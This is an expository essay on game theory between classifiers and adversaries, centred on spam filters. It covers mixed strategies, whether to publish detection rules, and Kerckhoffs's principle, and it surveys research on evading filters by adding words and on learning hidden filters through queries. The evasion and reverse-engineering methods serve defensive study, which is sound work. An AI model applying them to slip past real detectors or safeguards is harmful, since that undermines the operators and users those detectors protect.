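# Games between detectors and adversaries: how publishing a classifier's rules changes evasion

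## The game between a detector and an adversary

A detector is a classifier that sorts cases into acceptable and unacceptable, or eligible and ineligible. Examples include spam filters, fraud scores, malware scanners and the points formulas some governments use to select households for welfare. The defender is whoever operates the detector. An adversary is a party that changes its inputs so that the detector misclassifies them in its favour. For example, a spammer might reword a message, or a household might leave its refrigerator off a welfare form. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on other people's choices, treats the defender and adversary as two players and works out how each should act given what the other knows. An especially important decision for the defender is whether to publish the detection rule.

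Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out that almost all learning algorithms assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. An adversary deliberately breaks that assumption, either by tampering with the training data, which corrupts the detector itself, or by changing the input it submits at decision time, which is called evasion.

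### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan of play. The defender's strategy is a rule that accepts or rejects each possible input. The adversary starts from a natural input x, such as the message it would send if there were no filter, and chooses an altered input x′ to submit instead.

Each outcome has a numerical payoff. The defender loses from missed detections, when the detector accepts a bad case, and from false alarms, when it rejects a good one. Reducing one loss tends to increase the other because, as Papernot observes, a defence that catches more malicious inputs often flags more legitimate ones too. The adversary incurs a manipulation cost c(x, x′) for changing x to x′, and gains g if the detector accepts x′.

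A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. The adversary's best response to a known rule is to find the lowest-cost change that gets past the detector, make it if it costs less than g, and otherwise leave the input alone. A public rule can therefore still prevent evasion if getting past it costs the adversary more than g. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a cruder version of this cost in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. In their version, which is typical of research on image classifiers, any change up to a size ε has no cost and any larger change is not allowed. They note that size may matter little for malware, where the altered program only has to remain malicious.

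A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the concept. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) built the theory on the assumption that players act independently, without forming coalitions or communicating, which is roughly true of spammers and mail providers.

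In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Etessami (2026) states this condition formally in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* as u₁(s) + u₂(s) = 0 for every pair of choices s, so a single table of numbers describes the whole game. Detection games are seldom exactly zero-sum and instead have general payoffs, where one player's loss need not be the other's gain. For example, disguising spam takes effort that doesn't benefit the mail provider, and a false alarm hurts the provider without benefiting the spammer.

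Nash equilibrium suits games in which players choose without seeing each other's choices. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other observes the commitment and responds. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this structure in 1934 for a leading firm and its followers. Publishing a detection rule makes the defender the leader, but only if the commitment is real. If the defender can quietly switch rules after publication, the adversary has no reason to respond to the published one.

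### A filter that can run one check

Suppose a mail provider has the computing time to run only one of two checks on each message. One check catches spam that misspells telltale words, and the other catches spam that puts the sales pitch in a picture. A misspelt message that gets through is worth 1 to the spammer, and a picture message that gets through is worth 0.6, perhaps because fewer people respond to it. A message that is caught is worth nothing. The game is zero-sum, so the provider loses whatever the spammer gains.

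| | Spammer misspells | Spammer uses a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Provider checks spelling | 0 | 0.6 |
| Provider checks pictures | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, and no pair of pure strategies here is an equilibrium because one side can always do better by switching. The spammer does better to use a picture when the provider checks spelling, and to misspell when the provider checks pictures. The provider does better to check for whichever trick the spammer is using.

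The provider can end the chase with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Suppose it checks spelling with probability p, drawing afresh for every message. A misspelt message then gets through with probability 1 − p and earns the spammer 1 − p on average, while a picture message earns 0.6p. Raising p lowers the first average and raises the second. Since the spammer will choose the style with the higher average, the provider's best p makes them equal: 1 − p = 0.6p, so p = 1/1.6 = 0.625. Either style then earns the spammer 0.375 on average, and no mixture of the two earns more.

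The spammer can do the same kind of calculation. If it misspells with probability q, the provider loses an average of 0.6(1 − q) by checking spelling and q by checking pictures. These losses are equal when q = 0.375, so in equilibrium the spammer uses pictures, the less valuable style, in five messages out of eight, because the provider checks spelling more often. With that mix, the spammer gets an average of 0.375 whatever the provider does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two calculations give the same number, called the value of the game, in every finite zero-sum game.

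If the provider always checks spelling and announces this, the spammer uses pictures and earns 0.6. If it always checks pictures and announces this, the spammer earns 1. Publishing a fixed check therefore gives the spammer at least 0.6, compared with the game's value of 0.375. Suppose the provider instead announces only the probabilities, 0.625 for spelling and 0.375 for pictures, and keeps each draw secret. The spammer then gains nothing from the announcement, because both styles earn 0.375 against those odds.

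When players make fixed choices in a zero-sum game, moving first never helps, but it sometimes does no harm. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give a three-by-three example in which one row and one column meet at a payoff of 1, and neither player gains by switching. This is called a saddle point, and a player loses nothing by announcing its saddle-point choice. A provider with time for both checks would be in that position, but secrecy about a fixed rule matters when the defender cannot cover everything.

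When one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, publishing can reduce the provider's loss. Suppose misspelling takes the spammer effort worth 0.3 per message, whether or not the message gets through, while the harm to the provider stays the same. If the two choose without seeing each other's choice, the provider still loses 0.375 in equilibrium. Now suppose the provider publicly commits to checking spelling with probability 0.44. Misspelling then earns the spammer 0.56 − 0.3 = 0.26, and pictures earn 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.264, so the spammer chooses pictures and the provider loses only 0.264. The provider could not achieve this in secret, because if the spammer always used pictures, the provider would do better to check only pictures, and a spammer who foresaw that would go back to misspelling. The public commitment prevents the provider from making that switch. By a general theorem, a leader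 who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in equilibrium.

Papernot writes that the adversary's task is generally much easier when the defender commits first. His example is a watermark, a hidden response that a model's owner trains into the model to recognise stolen copies. The thief moves second, and removing a watermark is often easier than planting one robustly. The two claims are compatible because his defender commits to one fixed design, and a fixed commitment is also what hurts the defender in the mail example.

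If false alarms block some honest mail, adding 0.1 to the provider's loss for every spelling check, the provider still checks spelling as often as before in equilibrium. Its probabilities have to keep the spammer indifferent, and the spammer does not care about honest mail. The spammer, however, misspells more often, with probability 0.4375 rather than 0.375, and the provider's loss rises to 0.4375.

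### Four things a defender can disclose

"Publishing the rule" can mean several things. In the mail example, the provider can disclose that a detector exists, or the general method, which is that the filter looks for one of two styles at a time. It can also disclose the exact rule, including any probabilities in it, or the current random draw, meaning the check that will be applied to the next message. The table gives the spammer's average payoff in the zero-sum version of the game, for a provider that randomises and for one that always checks spelling.

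| The spammer knows | Provider checks spelling with probability 0.625 | Provider always checks spelling |
|---|---|---|
| that a detector exists | 0.375 | 0, if the spammer goes for the richer style |
| the general method | 0.375 | anything from 0 to 0.6, depending on the spammer's guess |
| the exact rule | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| the draw now in force | 0.75 | 0.6 (there is no separate draw) |

A provider that randomises needs to hide only the draw. Revealing the draw every time doubles the spammer's average gain, because the spammer gains 0.6 on the 62.5% of messages checked for spelling and 1 on the rest. A provider that knows its draws will leak should check spelling every time.

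If a provider's check is fixed, the exact rule and the draw are the same piece of information. Most detectors in service are like this, returning the same answer to the same input every time. Arguments about disclosing "the algorithm" can therefore easily go wrong when one person has a lottery in mind and another has a threshold in mind, because they are talking about different disclosures.

The right-hand column also contains the best result in the table, a loss of 0 for a fixed, secret check against a spammer who guesses badly. Secrecy works as long as the spammer doesn't know the check. Suppose the spammer misspells words until it discovers the check, then switches to pictures, and the provider never notices. The provider's loss with the fixed check is 0 before the discovery and 0.6 after it, compared with a steady 0.375 with the lottery, so the fixed check does better only if the secret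 lasts for more than 37.5% of the period. If the provider notices and reacts, the game continues over many rounds and the losses are different.

Hiding the probabilities of a lottery helps the provider less. If the provider tosses a fair coin to choose between the two checks, a spammer who knows this will always misspell, and the provider loses 0.5. Against a spammer who plays its own equilibrium mix, the provider loses 0.375 with the same coin. Secrecy therefore reduces the loss by 0.125, but the provider could get the same reduction with published probabilities by choosing better ones.

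*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) divides an adversary's knowledge more finely, into knowledge of the training data, the features the detector reads, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier. It also includes the feedback an adversary gets by submitting samples and seeing how the classifier labels them. Feedback matters most for a defender who hopes to keep a secret. An adversary who knows only the algorithm can use the labels to train a surrogate, an approximate copy of the detector, and work out evasions on it. Papernot reports that attacks designed this way are also likely to succeed against the original, because different models tend to make many of the same errors. He adds that an insider could leak the model, or somebody could take apart a device that runs it, and concludes that a secret design provides quite limited security.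 A defender that discloses only its method may therefore be gradually disclosing its exact rule too. If the defender uses a lottery, the same probing reveals the odds, which do not help the spammer, but not the result of the next draw.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and that its capture by the enemy should cause no trouble. In modern terms, a system should stay secure when everything about it except its key is public. Claude Shannon later stated the working assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the second principle together with the third, which asks for keys that are easy to change, and concludes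 that any secret in a security system is a possible point of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and its operators should be able to replace them easily.

The mail provider's lottery follows the principle. Its method and odds can be public, and the draw serves as a key that the provider replaces with every message. According to Carlini and colleagues, the defender of any classifier can legitimately keep random draws secret if each decision uses a new draw and the distribution is public. They give two tests for any secret on which a defence relies. The defender must be able to replace it efficiently after a leak, and an adversary who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second test, since the adversary can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

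The boundary of an ordinary classifier does poorly on both tests. Each accepted or rejected submission reveals a little about where it lies, and the defender has to retrain the classifier to replace it. A spam filter's boundary also has to follow the real difference between spam and ordinary mail, so a new boundary far from the old one will usually make a worse filter. Cryptographic keys don't have this problem, because one random key is as good as another. Once the boundary is public, the defender relies on the manipulation cost, which the defender does not fully control.

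Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a key in the cryptographic sense. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a classifier with a secret block. It assumed an attacker who knows the architecture, has the training data and can observe the output for every input, but lacks the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a design in which a key scrambles each image before it reaches the model. The model has to be trained on images scrambled in the same way, so changing the key means retraining the model, whereas Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be easy to replace.

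In the newsletter essay *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, the cryptographer Schneier (2002) explains why the principle is hard to apply outside cryptography. A cryptographic system can put all the secrets it needs into a key, but other systems have secrets scattered through them. His main example is airline security, where the screening procedures, the settings of the bomb-sniffing equipment and the design of the cockpit door are all potential secrets. He counts anything that must stay secret for the system to work as part of the key. By that test, a fixed detector's boundary is part of the key, though an awkward one. He also grades secrets by sensitivity, much as in the mail example. The exact placement of land mines must stay secret, whereas the method for choosing the places is less sensitive, though hiding it could still add some security.

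Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a system remain secure if its design is published, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Schneier treats publishing as a separate decision. He considers it worthwhile in cryptography because many outsiders are able and willing to examine a cipher, and because others on the same side need to build ciphers and can learn from the mistakes.

### What security researchers learned about openness

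Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what builders of AI systems can learn from that experience. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying mainly on obscurity, because a defender who does so runs a serious risk and may feel safer than they are. They also say that decades of closed systems have shown that opacity indirectly weakens designs.

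They draw three lessons. Engineers should write down a threat model, which lists the attacks that a system resists and those it does not. They should invite scrutiny from "many eyes", as the American standards body NIST does in its cryptographic competitions by requiring a full public description of every candidate. And where people cannot understand a technology or opt out of it, letting experts examine it on everyone's behalf can support public trust. These lessons are compatible with graded disclosure, which security researchers generally favour. The finder of a flaw tells the developer privately, and the public learns of it after there has been time for a repair.

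The evidence for these claims is accumulated professional experience, much of which, Hall and colleagues admit, survives as folklore. Their most detailed example is of companies and public bodies that posted supposedly anonymous records online and changed their habits only after researchers showed that people in the records were identifiable. The example supports scrutiny, but it also shows that nobody can take back what has been published.

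The lessons about threat models apply easily to detectors. The argument from many eyes is harder to transfer, because it concerns flaws that a developer can fix once somebody has pointed them out. The mail provider can run only one check at a time, and no number of reviewers could fix that. Hall and colleagues discuss a similar problem with metrics, the measurable stand-ins that AI systems optimise in place of a real goal. They cite Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and grant that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game. Yet a description of a system is badly incomplete without its metrics, and people who want to examine the system for bias need them. Hall and colleagues don't resolve this conflict, and say they know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful because its details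 are public.

That seems too strong, because firewalls and intrusion detectors are security systems, and Schneier counted their exact settings among the things that need more secrecy than the devices' placement or brand. In the same essay he asked, but did not answer, whether airlines should publish their rules for choosing passengers to search, which are also a detector.

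## A spam filter that plans for one evasion

The mail provider's two checks fitted into a table of four numbers. A real spam filter weighs thousands of words, and a spammer can rewrite a message in more ways than any table could list. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first formal treatment of the game at that scale. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up telltale ones with punctuation. Somebody then had to rebuild the filter by hand. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate the rebuilding by predicting how spammers would disguise their mail to get past the current filter, then computing the filter that best handles the disguised mail.

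### What each side wants

The defender assigns a utility U_C(verdict, truth) to each pair of verdict and true class, where + means spam and − means honest mail. Each feature i that the filter reads may also have a measuring cost Vᵢ. The cost is negligible for words in an email but large in counter-terrorism, where collecting a feature can take many staff and expensive equipment.

The spammer has a utility U_A for each outcome, and its manipulation cost W(x, x′) is the sum of the costs of the individual changes to the message. Write A(x) for the message the spammer actually sends and C for the filter's verdict. The two sides then try to maximise

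- defender: U_C = Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]
- spammer: U_A = Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where the outer sums run over all messages x and true classes y. Honest senders change nothing, so A(x) = x for their mail.

The filter is naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in honest mail, treats the words as independent, and multiplies the ratios together to get the odds that a message is spam. It blocks the message if the odds exceed a threshold set by the defender's utilities:

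[U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] / [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)]

If a correct verdict is worth 1, missed spam −1 and a false alarm −10, the threshold is 11/2 = 5.5.

### One message through both steps

Suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter checks for only three words. "Pills" appears in 60% of spam and 4% of honest mail, "seminar" in 10% of spam and 40% of honest mail, and "thanks" in 20% of spam and 40% of honest mail. Missing words count as evidence too, so the odds that a message with "pills" and neither of the other words is spam are (0.6/0.04) × (0.9/0.6) × (0.8/0.6) = 30 to 1, and the filter blocks it.

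The spammer gains 20 if the message gets through and loses 1 for each word added, but cannot remove "pills". Dalvi and colleagues measure the distance to the threshold in logarithms, which turn the multiplied odds into a sum. Here the distance is ln 30 − ln 5.5 = 1.70. Adding "thanks" lowers the log odds by only 0.98, but adding "seminar" lowers them by 1.79. The spammer therefore does best by adding only "seminar", for a net gain of 19.

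When thousands of words each take a different amount of effort to change, finding the disguise that takes the least effort is a form of the knapsack problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log odds to whole steps, so that a computer could solve the problem for small gaps in the log odds and use those answers to solve it for larger ones, to any precision they wanted.

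The defender then works out what disguised spam looks like. Honest mail is the same as before, so only the frequency of each message among spam needs correcting:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unchanged. Messages with both "pills" and "seminar" were originally 4.8% of spam. Adding the 43.2% that used to contain only "pills" brings this to 48%, while only 0.96% of honest mail contains both words. The odds rise from 5 to 50, so the new filter blocks the disguised messages.

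| Words in the message | Share of honest mail | Share of spam before disguise | Old filter | Share of spam after disguise | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 1.44% | 43.2% | blocks | 0% | accepts |
| pills, thanks | 0.96% | 10.8% | blocks | 0% | accepts |
| pills, seminar | 0.96% | 4.8% | accepts | 48% | blocks |
| pills, seminar, thanks | 0.64% | 1.2% | accepts | 12% | blocks |

The new filter catches 60% of spam, compared with 54% for the old filter before anyone tried to evade it. It also blocks 1.6% of honest mail, down from 2.4%, because it lets the plain "pills" message through. Spammers no longer send that message, so anyone who does is presumably honest.

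However, the new filter accepts the original spam. A spammer who learned the new rule would stop adding "seminar", and the filter would then catch only the 6% of spam that contained both words to begin with. The new filter is a best response to a spammer who is still trying to beat the old one, so the spammer has in effect committed first. A defender who had to publish the rule would do better to block every message containing "pills". That rule catches 60% of spam whatever the spammers know, since they cannot remove the word, but it also blocks 4% of honest mail. Secrecy lets the defender block 2.4 percentage points less honest mail for as long as it lasts.

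### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections of email. Ling-Spam, from a linguistics mailing list, has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and worked under one of three sets of rules. In "add words", the spammer lost 1 point for each extra word. In "add length", the spammer lost 0.1 points for each extra character, so longer words lost more points. In "synonym", the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, losing 1 point for each replacement, which kept the sales pitch roughly intact. The defender's penalty for a false alarm was 10, 100 or 1,000 points.

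The table gives the number of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages that each filter missed when the penalty was 10.

| | No disguise | Add words | Add length | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 94 | 481 | 477 | 408 |
| Adversary-aware filter | not reported | 93 | 94 | 164 |

When spammers added words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the adversary-aware filter did about as well as the ordinary filter had on undisguised mail. Synonyms were harder to undo. At a penalty of 1,000, the adversary-aware filter was more cautious and missed 164 messages with added words and 229 with synonyms. Across all the settings on Ling-Spam, it raised only one false alarm, in the synonym scenario with the lowest penalty. On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the ordinary filter's average utility fell below zero when spam was disguised.

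These gains are large, but the conditions favoured the defender. The simulated spammer attacked the old filter, and the defender knew exactly what each change cost the spammer and how much the spammer would pay. The experiments therefore measure what a defender gains by moving second with full information, not how the new filter would perform against spammers who knew about it.

### Why they stopped after one round

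An equilibrium would deal with that problem, because neither side could gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a special case, where some changes to a message may be impossible but all the others are equally difficult. Even in that case, computing the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has.

Computing an equilibrium is far harder in the general case because there are so many strategies. With n yes-or-no words there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a filter assigns a verdict to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ filters. That is 256 filters for three words and more than 10³⁰⁸ for ten, and the best algorithms known at the time could take time exponential in the number of filters. Dalvi and colleagues also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they thought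 highly unrealistic for spammers. Game theory gave them no guidance on how to play against an opponent who doesn't. Later researchers made the computation manageable by restricting the filters and the changes spammers could make, and trained email filters to an equilibrium.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words to messages. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy on the current filter's verdicts and planned against that copy, and then the defender responded. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. The three-word example shows why. Once spammers adopt "seminar", the word becomes a sign of spam, so they drop it. It then looks innocent again, and they go back to using it.

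### When the defender misjudges the spammer

The method assumes that both sides know all of each other's parameters. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely, but think each side could make a rough guess. In the three-word example, a rough guess can fail badly. If some spammers never disguise their mail, the new filter accepts all their plain "pills" messages, because the defender was certain that nobody would send them.

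*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the certainty with probabilities. Its approach, adversarial risk analysis, takes the side of one player and treats the other's choice as a random event to forecast. It multiplies P(x|+) by the probability that the spammer would turn a spam message x into x′, whereas the earlier method counts x towards x′ either fully or not at all. In the example, the plain message's odds are 30 times the chance that a spammer leaves it alone, so the filter should block it if that chance is above 5.5/30, or about 18%.

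To get these probabilities, the defender describes the spammer's gains, costs and attitude to risk as ranges of values and draws from them many times. For each draw, a computer finds the spammer's best attack, and the probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it is best. Naveiro and colleagues used 1,000 draws. The hardest part to estimate is the spammer's belief about what the filter will do, because a careful spammer's belief depends on what the defender expects of spammers, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping this regress when no more information is available, and in practice they use the defender's estimate with some uncertainty around it. Publishing the filter would largely remove this uncertainty, but it would also help the spammer.

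They tried the method on Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, against a spammer who could add one word. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 76% for ordinary naive Bayes under the same attack. They also tested a faster version, which sampled only half the possible original messages, against a spammer who could add two words. Its accuracy was 90% on Spambase, 82% on a set of Enron emails and 96% on Ling-Spam. Ordinary naive Bayes scored 72%, 53% and 80%, and missed all the spam in the Enron and Ling-Spam sets.

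The more relevant comparison is with a filter that assumes common knowledge. When the spammer's beliefs were close to what the defender had assumed, the two filters performed about equally well, though the probabilistic one did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from what the defender had assumed, the common-knowledge filter lost accuracy while the probabilistic one stayed above 87%. This supports dropping the common-knowledge assumption, but the test varied only the spammer's beliefs. The defender's estimates of the spammer's gains and costs were still centred on the true values, which a real provider would not know.

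### How many queries it takes to learn a hidden filter

The other half of the common-knowledge assumption is that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this unrealistic and ask what a spammer could find out by experiment. Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other message to learn its verdict. Each submission is a query. The adversary also has an ideal message and a cost a(x) for sending x instead. The lowest possible cost of evasion against a filter c is

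MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x that c accepts

The adversary only needs to find one accepted message with a low enough cost, not reconstruct the filter. Lowd and Meek call a family of filters k-learnable if an adversary can always find an accepted message that costs at most k times the lowest cost of any accepted message. The number of queries must grow at most polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. This means it grows no faster than some fixed power of these quantities, which rules out trying every combination of features.

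Two bounds have been proved for linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the adversary can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost of evasion, for any small ε. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, and every change costs the same, the adversary can get within a factor of 2. In the yes-or-no case, deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is as hard as the knapsack problem, so the adversary finds a low-cost evasion while still not knowing much of the filter.

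Some rules are hard to discover. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that accepts only two messages. The adversary already knows the one that is less useful to it, and can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. But mail providers could never use such a filter, because they have to accept a huge variety of legitimate mail.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to the labels. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only English words from a fixed list. With a list of 23,000 words, the median successful run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to about 24,000 and 10,000. More than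 half the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more, within the proven limit of twice the minimum.

The median query counts may be too low because they exclude the runs in which the spammer couldn't begin the attack, which were 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs. They may also be too high, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and say that somebody who knew about spam could manage with far fewer queries. At the same false alarm rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, yet it took less than half as many queries to evade, because more of its words carried large weights.

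A spammer who cannot query the filter can still evade it by guessing which words to add, but has to add more of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found that a spammer without feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested by adding 150 words or fewer. With test queries, 30 words were enough.

### How far the result extends

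*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the result from linear filters to any detector whose accepted or rejected cases form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. Many anomaly detectors qualify, such as those that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries, but finding an evasion that requires close to the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many when the size of the change is measured as a weighted sum of the individual changes. Keeping most of the boundary secret therefore does not prevent evasion.

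Vorobeychik and Li (2014) claim more broadly, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, that if a defender can efficiently learn a good rule from examples, an adversary can efficiently learn the same rule from enough examples of its verdicts. They conclude that reverse engineering is easy in practice. However, their adversary's copy is accurate only on average, over the kind of input the detector ordinarily receives. For the filter that accepts only two messages, a copy that rejects everything could be almost perfectly accurate, but it would be useless to a spammer. Still, the result shows that complexity won't protect a rule the defender learned from data by a method anyone can use.

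An adversary who copies a randomised filter will get some inputs wrong. Vorobeychik and Li show that if the defender uses one classifier with probability p and another otherwise, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the best copy is wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p). For example, if two filters disagree on 10% of mail and the defender chooses between them with a fair coin, the best copy is wrong on 5%. But good filters tend to agree, and in the experiments the benefit shrank as the defender trained on more data.

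### The price of a secret

When spam filters like these are kept secret, the adversary has to query them to find a way past, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on the adversary's access. Nelson and colleagues assume that the adversary knows which features the filter reads and can submit any combination of them, and that the filter always gives the same answer and does not change during the attack. They acknowledge that these assumptions won't always hold, but a public email service comes fairly close to meeting them, since anyone can open an account and send messages to it.

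If such a service let each account receive 100 test messages a day, the median run against the maximum entropy filter, which took 119,000 queries, would need 1,190 account-days, or 170 accounts for a week. With a limit of 10 messages a day, finishing in a week would take 1,700 accounts. If the provider sold the same filter as a sealed product that customers ran on their own computers, it could not limit the queries.

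The provider can also retrain the filter before the spammer has finished learning how it works. Lowd and Meek's preliminary results suggest that frequent retraining works against added words, especially when the newest examples count for more. They left open how much of what a spammer learns about the old filter would still be useful against the new one. Probably a fair amount would, since a good new boundary usually lies near the old one.

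## Email filters trained to an equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues gave up on computing an equilibrium because there were too many possible filters. Five years later, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, made it possible to find one with calculus. They limited the provider to filters that add up weighted features, and they let the sender change each feature of a message gradually, even by a fraction of a word. They call the model a prediction game, and "static" means that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, corrected the theory and ran larger tests.

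### What each side pays

The filter gives a message x the score w·x, where w contains one weight for each feature, and blocks the message if the score is positive. The provider has n training messages x₁ to xₙ, with labels yᵢ that are +1 for spam and −1 for honest mail. It chooses w, while the sender turns each xᵢ into x′ᵢ. Each side tries to make its own cost as low as possible:

- provider: θ_P(w, x′) = Σ aᵢ ℓ_P(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_P × ½‖w‖²
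- sender: θ_S(w, x′) = Σ bᵢ ℓ_S(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_S × (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The first term in each line is a loss. The provider's loss ℓ_P is high when the filter misclassifies a message, and the sender's loss ℓ_S is high when a message gets a high spam score. The positive multipliers aᵢ and bᵢ, which add up to 1 for each side, let some messages count more than others. The second term is a regulariser, which penalises extreme choices. The provider's penalises large weights, which makes the filter less likely to fit chance patterns in the training sample. The sender's is its manipulation cost, which grows with the square of the change to each message. ρ_P and ρ_S set the strength of the two penalties.

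"The sender" is a single player that stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not. Honest senders and the provider both want honest mail to arrive. The sender's and provider's interests conflict over spam, but Brückner and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to assume, as a zero-sum model would, that the sender wants to do the provider as much harm as possible.

A game with one word and one spam message shows how the provider's and sender's losses interact. The filter gives the word a weight w. The message starts with an amount 1 of the word, which the sender can reduce to z. The provider's loss is 1 − wz + ½w², and the sender's is wz + ½(1 − z)². The provider's best response is then w = z, and the sender's is z = 1 − w. If the provider trains on undisguised spam, it sets w = 1. The sender then removes the word completely, and the provider's loss is 1.5, more than the loss of 1 from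 ignoring the word. If the two sides keep taking turns to respond, w alternates between 1 and 0. The provider can avoid this cycle by solving directly for the equilibrium, w = z = 0.5, where its loss is 0.875.

### When there is exactly one equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists under three conditions, and that it is the only one if three more hold.

| Needed for | Condition | What it rules out |
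|---|---|---|
| existence | Both losses are convex (they never bend downwards) and their curvature changes without jumps | counting each error as 0 or 1; losses with a sharp corner |
| existence | Both regularisers are strongly convex | a side that can make some changes without paying for them |
| existence | Each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set | unlimited weights or changes; words that are strictly present or absent |
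| uniqueness | The two losses have the same curvature at every score | a sender whose loss is a straight line facing a provider whose loss is curved |
| uniqueness | The product ρ_P × ρ_S is above a certain bound | weakly penalised weights in a game where disguise is cheap |
| uniqueness | Either aᵢ = bᵢ for every message, or the cost of changing one message does not depend on changes to the others | a spammer who pays once to reword a whole campaign, if the two sides also value messages differently |

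The conditions for an equilibrium to exist are mostly technical. Treating words as divisible is unrealistic, but Brückner and colleagues expect it to produce a filter that is somewhat too defensive, though less so than a worst-case filter. They call matching curvature a crucial restriction. The provider can satisfy it by assuming that the sender's loss is a mirror image of its own, but real spammers' losses may not have that shape. The last condition also fits spam poorly, because networks of hijacked computers generate messages from spammers' templates, so one change to a template can alter thousands of messages.

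A strongly convex cost gives each side exactly one best response to any move by the other, and this response changes continuously with the other's move. The function that takes a pair of moves to the pair of best responses is therefore a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself. Such a map leaves at least one pair of moves unchanged. Each move in that pair is the best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

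The proof of uniqueness uses a theorem that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. Here, the vector g lists how fast each side's cost rises as that side changes its own move. If there were two equilibria, s and t, neither side could lower its cost at s by moving towards t, so g(s)·(t − s) ≥ 0. Likewise, g(t)·(s − t) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (g(s) − g(t))·(s − t) ≤ 0. The proof then shows that under the six conditions this product is positive for any two different points, so there cannot be two equilibria.

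To show that the product is positive, Brückner and colleagues give the slopes suitable positive weights and split the matrix of their derivatives into three parts. The first contains the curvature of the losses, and matching curvatures keep it from being negative in any direction. The second combines some of the penalties with the cross effects, which are how much one side's move changes the other side's slope. The bound on ρ_P × ρ_S ensures that these penalties outweigh the cross effects. The third contains the rest of the penalties, and the condition on multipliers and message costs keeps it from being negative.

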